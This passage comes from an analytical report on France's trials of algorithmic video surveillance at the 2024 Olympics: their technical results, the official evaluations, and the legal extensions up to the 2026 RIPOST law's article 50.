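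The few checks that took place were of limited help. SNCF reviewed incidents reported to its command post and found none that its cameras had been set to detect. It also looked into crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras set to measure density could have seen it. Strictly speaking, the software had missed nothing, but a station manager would have received no warning. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering the restricted area. The prefecture checked whether there had been others only when the committee asked, and found none, which was a good result but from a very small test.

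When precision is reported without recall (the share of real episodes detected), a high alert threshold makes the software look better than it is. Suppose 100 episodes of dangerous crowding occur. With a low threshold, the software detects 90 of them and raises 60 false alerts, so its precision is 60%. With a high threshold, it detects 20 and raises one false alert. Its precision rises to 95%, but it misses 80 episodes instead of 10.

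Users set high thresholds with good reason, because operators swamped with alerts stop paying attention. A typical density setting required more than ten people at over five per square metre, and RATP set the speed for crowd movements so high that none triggered an alert during the Olympics. But the resulting precision is weak evidence of whether the software would detect a crush while there was still time to act.

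Users also judged correctness differently. SNCF counted a detected bucket or broom as correct but irrelevant, and one maintenance worker could trigger a series of alerts. Comparisons between users are therefore rough, but the gap between the results for intrusions and abandoned objects is too wide for these differences to explain.

### Few interventions among many police

The Comité d'évaluation found extremely few interventions that would not have happened without the software. It counted one by the police prefecture, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, and seven by SNCF, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. Dumont and de La Gontrie give the same totals. In the most serious case, the software alerted an SNCF operator to a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who had gone under the front of a train. Police later arrested the person elsewhere.

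RATP claimed 62 operational interventions. According to the committee, these were cases that operators passed to the security control room, and staff intervened in only a few of them. In Cannes, the only alert that brought officers to the scene was for a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground.

The Games were a poor setting for finding interventions prompted by the software's alerts. An average of about 30,000 police officers and gendarmes were on duty in the Paris region each day, and Nuñez told the Assemblée nationale that many reports of people in forbidden areas or going the wrong way came in by radio. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium, the prefecture had pointed one camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding, so alerts there could test the software but were unlikely to give the police new information.

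At Vaires-sur-Marne, by contrast, the police used VSA to watch a large area that was closed to the public and had no permanent patrols. They could send a drone or officers on bicycles to check an alert. The software was useful there because few people were watching the area and the police could still respond.

### The users' case for more time

All four users wanted to continue. They argued that the software becomes more useful as staff learn to choose cameras and set thresholds, and that it would help more on ordinary days, when fewer officers are around. According to the Comité d'évaluation, RATP halved the time it took to intervene after an alert. Five of SNCF's six video operators favoured further trials, and one said he did not mind the false alerts because he could always see what had caused them. Police officers were more divided, and one told the committee during the Olympics that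 the software was "perhaps the future, not the present".

The results from Cannes partly support the argument about time. The town's first trial, at the 2024 film festival, produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, about two a minute, and none required anyone to intervene. By the Christmas market, the town had chosen better camera positions and raised the alert thresholds, and its officers had become much more positive. Weapon detection had improved, as the software now spotted soldiers' rifles that it had missed in May. But the officers were happier partly because they received fewer alerts, and nobody measured how many events the software missed because of the higher thresholds.

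The argument about staffing is plausible but has less evidence behind it. In its support, SNCF had three interventions in its short trials before the Games, compared with four during the Olympics and Paralympics together. The prefecture's results count against it. The prefecture ran eleven trials between the Games and the end of December, after its reinforcements had left, and the committee attributes no intervention to any of them. However, these events were short, and a high-risk match like France–Israel doesn't show what happens under ordinary staffing. Fewer officers would also mean fewer people to answer an alert, and the prefecture already found it difficult to spare one operator to watch for alerts full-time.

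## Verdicts on the trials and the extension to 2030

The 2023 Olympics law required the trials to be evaluated, and the Comité d'évaluation completed this work in January 2025. The committee found that the users had largely followed the rules, but it was much less positive about what the software had achieved.

### Compliance and public awareness

The committee found no case where a user ran the software at an event, in a place or for a purpose that the law did not allow. Users had obtained their authorisations, written their risk assessments and kept the required registers. RATP stored recordings for 24 hours, SNCF for 14 days, and the police prefecture and Cannes for 30 days, all within the legal limit. The most serious lapse was the prefecture's late publication of the order for the start of the Games. During the first trial in Cannes, officers also had no personal logins because the supplier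 had not planned for them, so the records could not show who had looked at what. The town corrected this for its later trials.

The committee added that no association or trade union had reported any misuse. This is weak evidence, since few people knew enough about the trials to complain. SNCF put up 150 posters and the prefecture 40, but committee members often saw people walk past without noticing them. During the Olympics, only 32 people opened SNCF's web page about the experiment. Students from Sciences Po, working with the CNIL, interviewed 40 rail passengers, who had trouble telling VSA from facial recognition. The committee thought the public information was too discreet and suggested annual public meetings if the trials continued.

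The CNIL had the power to check compliance more independently. In a complaint about VSA at the Games, La Quadrature du Net (2024) pointed out that paragraph X of article 10 made the CNIL responsible for monitoring how users applied the article, with its usual powers of investigation. But the committee's account of compliance relies on its members' visits and what the users showed them, and cites no CNIL inspection. The formal notices that the CNIL announced in *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (CNIL, 2024) concerned other software, which the state and several towns were using outside the experiment.

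The committee found no discriminatory use but described how users could target a group, for example by running the software on a single stand of a stadium to watch a younger or poorer crowd. SNCF reduced this risk by letting only managers change the settings. The committee could not show that VSA had deterred anyone from going out or made people feel safer.

It also commissioned the polling firm Verian to question 1,005 people online in December 2024. Of these, 81% favoured AI cameras that detect a risky situation without recognising anyone, and 76% favoured cameras that recognise people. Most also feared that AI would make general surveillance commonplace (62%) and that someone would misuse it (59%). When Verian asked about priorities for public safety, 38% chose more police on the streets and 18% chose AI video. Only one in five said they knew exactly what the Olympic experiment was.

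The poll does not show support for the limits in the 2023 law, because the two approval figures are very close and most respondents would also have accepted the facial recognition that the law prohibits.

### "Limited but real"

The Comité d'évaluation described the operational value of VSA as "limited but real". It called the technical results uneven and said that extremely few interventions were due to the software alone. The software helped most where there were too few officers to watch an area but enough to reach it in time. The committee concluded that the experimental system "as it stands" did not infringe civil liberties in its design or use, and it found no breach of the constitution, EU law or French rules.

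Both findings are narrower than they sound. The word "real" rests on eight interventions across 33 events, and "as it stands" refers to short trials at selected events, with a ban on biometric data. The committee wrote that an experiment this restricted, with so few products, could not support any general judgement on AI in video surveillance. It also declined to recommend whether to abandon the experiment, prolong it or make it permanent, because it considered that a political choice outside its remit.

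The committee left parliament with several questions about algorithmic video surveillance (VSA). It asked whether dropping VSA would make anyone less safe, given that the law reserved it for a few large events. If VSA continued, the committee asked whether parliament should remove fire and fall detection, or let the software match an abandoned bag to its owner by the colour of their clothes. The most far-reaching option was to allow VSA for any purpose connected with people's safety and let each user choose what to detect. The committee thought this would make VSA an ordinary police technique, available even to intelligence services and border police.

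The government's delegation for the Games was less hesitant and, in its contribution to the report, asked for a law extending VSA permanently to everyday security, with simpler procedures. It argued that the technology needed time to mature and that the 2030 Winter Games would require police to control access to vast, unfenced mountain areas. The trials give the second argument some support, because VSA was most useful at the large rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne, but that argument is much less relevant to a stadium in a dense suburb.

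### Two parliamentary reports

The Senate report by Dumont and de La Gontrie, summarised in *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*, followed in February 2025. The senators found the results too limited to justify either making VSA permanent or abandoning it, citing the tight timetable, the short periods of use, the small number of products and the exceptional police presence. They favoured prolonging the experiment.

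Their diagnosis matches the committee's, and more time could have fixed several of these problems. But if a trial continues whenever its results are unclear, it can go on indefinitely. To avoid that, parliament would have had to decide beforehand what result would count as failure.

Martineau and Peu reviewed security at the Games as a whole in *Bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité*, their March 2025 report to the Assemblée nationale. They judged it a success, with no major incident apart from the sabotage of railway lines on the eve of the opening ceremony. Dumortier, a legal adviser to the national human rights commission, notes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026) that parliamentary reports used the phrase "security success". He contrasts this praise with the attention that VSA had received before the Games. Because so many officers were on duty,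 the overall result is almost no evidence of how well the software worked.

### The first extension fails and the second succeeds

Parliament voted to extend the experiment to 2027 without waiting for a long debate on these reports, using an amendment to a bill on public transport security. The Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension on 24 April 2025 (decision 2025-878 DC). La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the court that the French constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and that the judges had found none. The court ruled on procedure and did not assess VSA itself.

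The experiment had already ended on 31 March. Police kept authorising the software almost until then, including its use by SNCF on the weekend of 15 and 16 March, when France played Scotland at rugby and Paris Saint-Germain played Marseille.

The government then put the extension in its bill on the 2030 Winter Games, where the link was easier to defend. A deputy reporting on the bill told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that the people she interviewed had often reassured her about the timetable, because security preparations for Paris had only gathered pace two years before the Games. She was not fully satisfied, since time had run short in 2024, notably for VSA. According to a separate Assemblée nationale paper on the bill, the lessons of 2024 did not fully apply to 2030.

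In December 2025, opponents in the chamber tried to remove the extension. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), they argued that private companies wrote the algorithms without any real public control, and that some towns were already using VSA illegally. The first point was overstated, since state bodies had tested the products before the trials. The evaluation committee had already made the second point and asked the authorities to stop the use of such systems.

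The law of 20 March 2026 revived the experiment until 31 December 2027. By then, France had gone almost a year without a legal basis for it. Although the law was about the Winter Games, the new end date fell two years before they were due to begin. This left time for rehearsal, but police could not use VSA at the Games themselves unless parliament extended the experiment again.

### The RIPOST law

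Within two months, Parliament was discussing another extension. The RIPOST bill, named after its aim of "immediate responses" to public disorder, covered matters from fireworks to illegal raves. The interior minister promoting it, Laurent Nuñez, had authorised the trials in Paris as prefect of police. The Senate debated article 19, on VSA, on 20 May 2026 and adopted the bill, *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (Sénat, 2026), six days later under an accelerated procedure.

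The Assemblée nationale's law committee then deleted article 19 by adopting *Amendement n°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026), in which the Socialist group cited the evaluations of the Olympic trials. The government responded with an amendment in the Assemblée to restore the article and its 2030 end date.

Opponents in the Assemblée nationale tried at least to keep the 2027 date. The Socialists argued in their sub-amendment that the results were now known. The Greens wrote in theirs that no evaluation had convincingly shown that VSA was effective. Its signatories included Sandra Regol, who had sat on the evaluation committee. The right-wing UDR group called VSA operationally useful and proposed an amendment to restore the Senate's wording, which allowed authorisations to last as long as the permit for the cameras.

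The deputies' version went back to the Senate on 17 July. A joint committee of both houses then agreed on the text, with 2030 as the end date, and the Senate adopted it on 21 July. On 14 August the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law but struck down several parts, as AFP reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). One problem was that the scope of a rule on pseudonyms for police officers was imprecise, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme* (2026). The Conseil's decision, 2026-915 DC, left the VSA article in place, and it became article 50 of the RIPOST law.

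### Places and time limits under article 50

The joint committee's text appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant l'ordre public, la sécurité et la tranquillité* (2026). It rewrites the first paragraph of article 10 of the 2023 law. VSA may still only detect predetermined events in real time, to prevent terrorism or serious harm to people. But the police may now use it in more places, and the maximum length of an authorisation depends on the place:

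- **Venues for events at particular risk**, with their surroundings and the transport that serves them: one month, renewable.
- **Buildings and places open to the public that are permanently at particular risk**, with their surroundings: as long as the permit for the cameras.
- **Buildings and places open to the public that are at risk because of exceptional circumstances**, with their surroundings: as long as those circumstances are likely to last, up to three months, renewable.
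- **Cameras on drones and other aircraft**: as long as the permission for those cameras.

The interior minister decides which buildings and places qualify by publishing a list. The prefect must still authorise the software at each one and give reasons.

The first category is also broader. The 2023 law covered sporting, recreational and cultural events, and the new text adds the unqualified word "events". On its face, this could include a political rally or a state ceremony if its size or circumstances put it at particular risk.

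One change strengthens a safeguard by requiring the prefect to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer hold, which is close to what the Conseil constitutionnel had required in 2023. But article 50 does not adopt the Defender of Rights' proposal to publish authorisations 48 hours in advance, so opponents of a renewed authorisation could still find out about it too late to challenge it. It also omits the compulsory training that the evaluation committee had raised.

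### The "small steps" objection

In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), La Quadrature du Net accuses the authorities of a "strategy of small steps". It argues that they are gradually making VSA part of everyday life while calling it an experiment, which prevents a real public debate on whether to accept it. The CNIL had similarly written in 2019 that experiments should not serve to accustom people to intrusive surveillance. The evaluation committee also warned of habituation.

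The sequence of measures largely supports the charge:

| Measure | Outcome | End date | Places covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Olympics law | Became law on 19 May 2023 | 31 March 2025 | Events at particular risk and the transport serving them |
| Transport security bill | Court removed the extension on 24 April 2025 | 2027 | Never took effect |
| 2030 Games law | Became law on 20 March 2026 | 31 December 2027 | As in 2023 |
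| RIPOST law | Court upheld most of it on 14 August 2026 | 31 December 2030 | Also listed buildings and places open to the public |

A trial that was to last about 22 months may now end more than seven and a half years after it was first authorised. The previous extension became law in March 2026, and in May the Senate was debating a longer and wider experiment, too soon for anyone to have evaluated new trials. The delegation for the Games had already asked for permanent, everyday use in January 2025.

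The claim about public debate is weaker. Deputies argued over VSA each time, the law committee voted it down once, and the experiment lapsed for almost a year, although the court stopped it on a technicality. But each extension was a small part of a bill about something else, and La Quadrature notes that the RIPOST debate centred on illegal raves.

The objection is weakest on what the software may do. Article 50 keeps the ban on facial recognition and biometric data, although the Senate had passed a separate bill on biometric recognition in public places in June 2023. The joint committee also rejected an attempt by the deputy Paul Midy to legalise software that analyses shoppers' movements in supermarkets. But it approved another, much narrower experiment, in which cameras on motorway maintenance vehicles may analyse the speed and path of traffic to warn of danger. The evaluation committee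 responded to fears of more intrusive tools by saying that such tools would depend on a future political choice. That is true, but La Quadrature's complaint is that each step makes the next choice easier.

Because the surveillance is legally an "experiment", parliament can extend it and so put off the review of results that the Conseil constitutionnel expects before any permanent law, while police use the software in more places.

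Another trial is reasonable, since the events of 2024 could not show how useful VSA would be on ordinary days. But a trial at permanent sites would need a comparison with similar places without VSA and a check on how many incidents the software missed. Article 50 requires neither. Without them, parliament could have data on more alerts by 2030 but know little more about whether the software makes anyone safer.

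### Sites, suppliers and the Stade de France

When La Quadrature reviewed the situation on 9 September 2026, the minister's list of sites was still unknown. It was also unclear whether Wintics and the other companies selected in 2023 would supply the software again, or whether the evaluation committee would return. La Quadrature feared that the list could affect every town in France. Its summary of the new limit as three months, renewable indefinitely, omits the longer authorisations for places at permanent risk, which are the bigger change.

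Matches and concerts at the Stade de France already fall under the rule for events, so the prefect of police can authorise VSA there for a month at a time. If the minister also lists the stadium as permanently at risk, the prefect could approve the software for much longer, including on days without a match. To justify the listing, the minister could cite the 2015 suicide bombings at the stadium, as Nuñez did when he authorised VSA for the France–Israel match in 2024.

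Such an authorisation could last only as long as the permit for the cameras. At the France–Israel match, the cameras at the entrances had a permit for just two matches, so the police would need to run the software on cameras with a longer permit. Technicians would have time to calibrate permanent cameras properly, and these cameras might avoid some of the false alerts that came from temporary ones placed far from the crowd. On most days, the software would analyse images of people who live or work in Saint-Denis walking past the stadium, instead of a match crowd.
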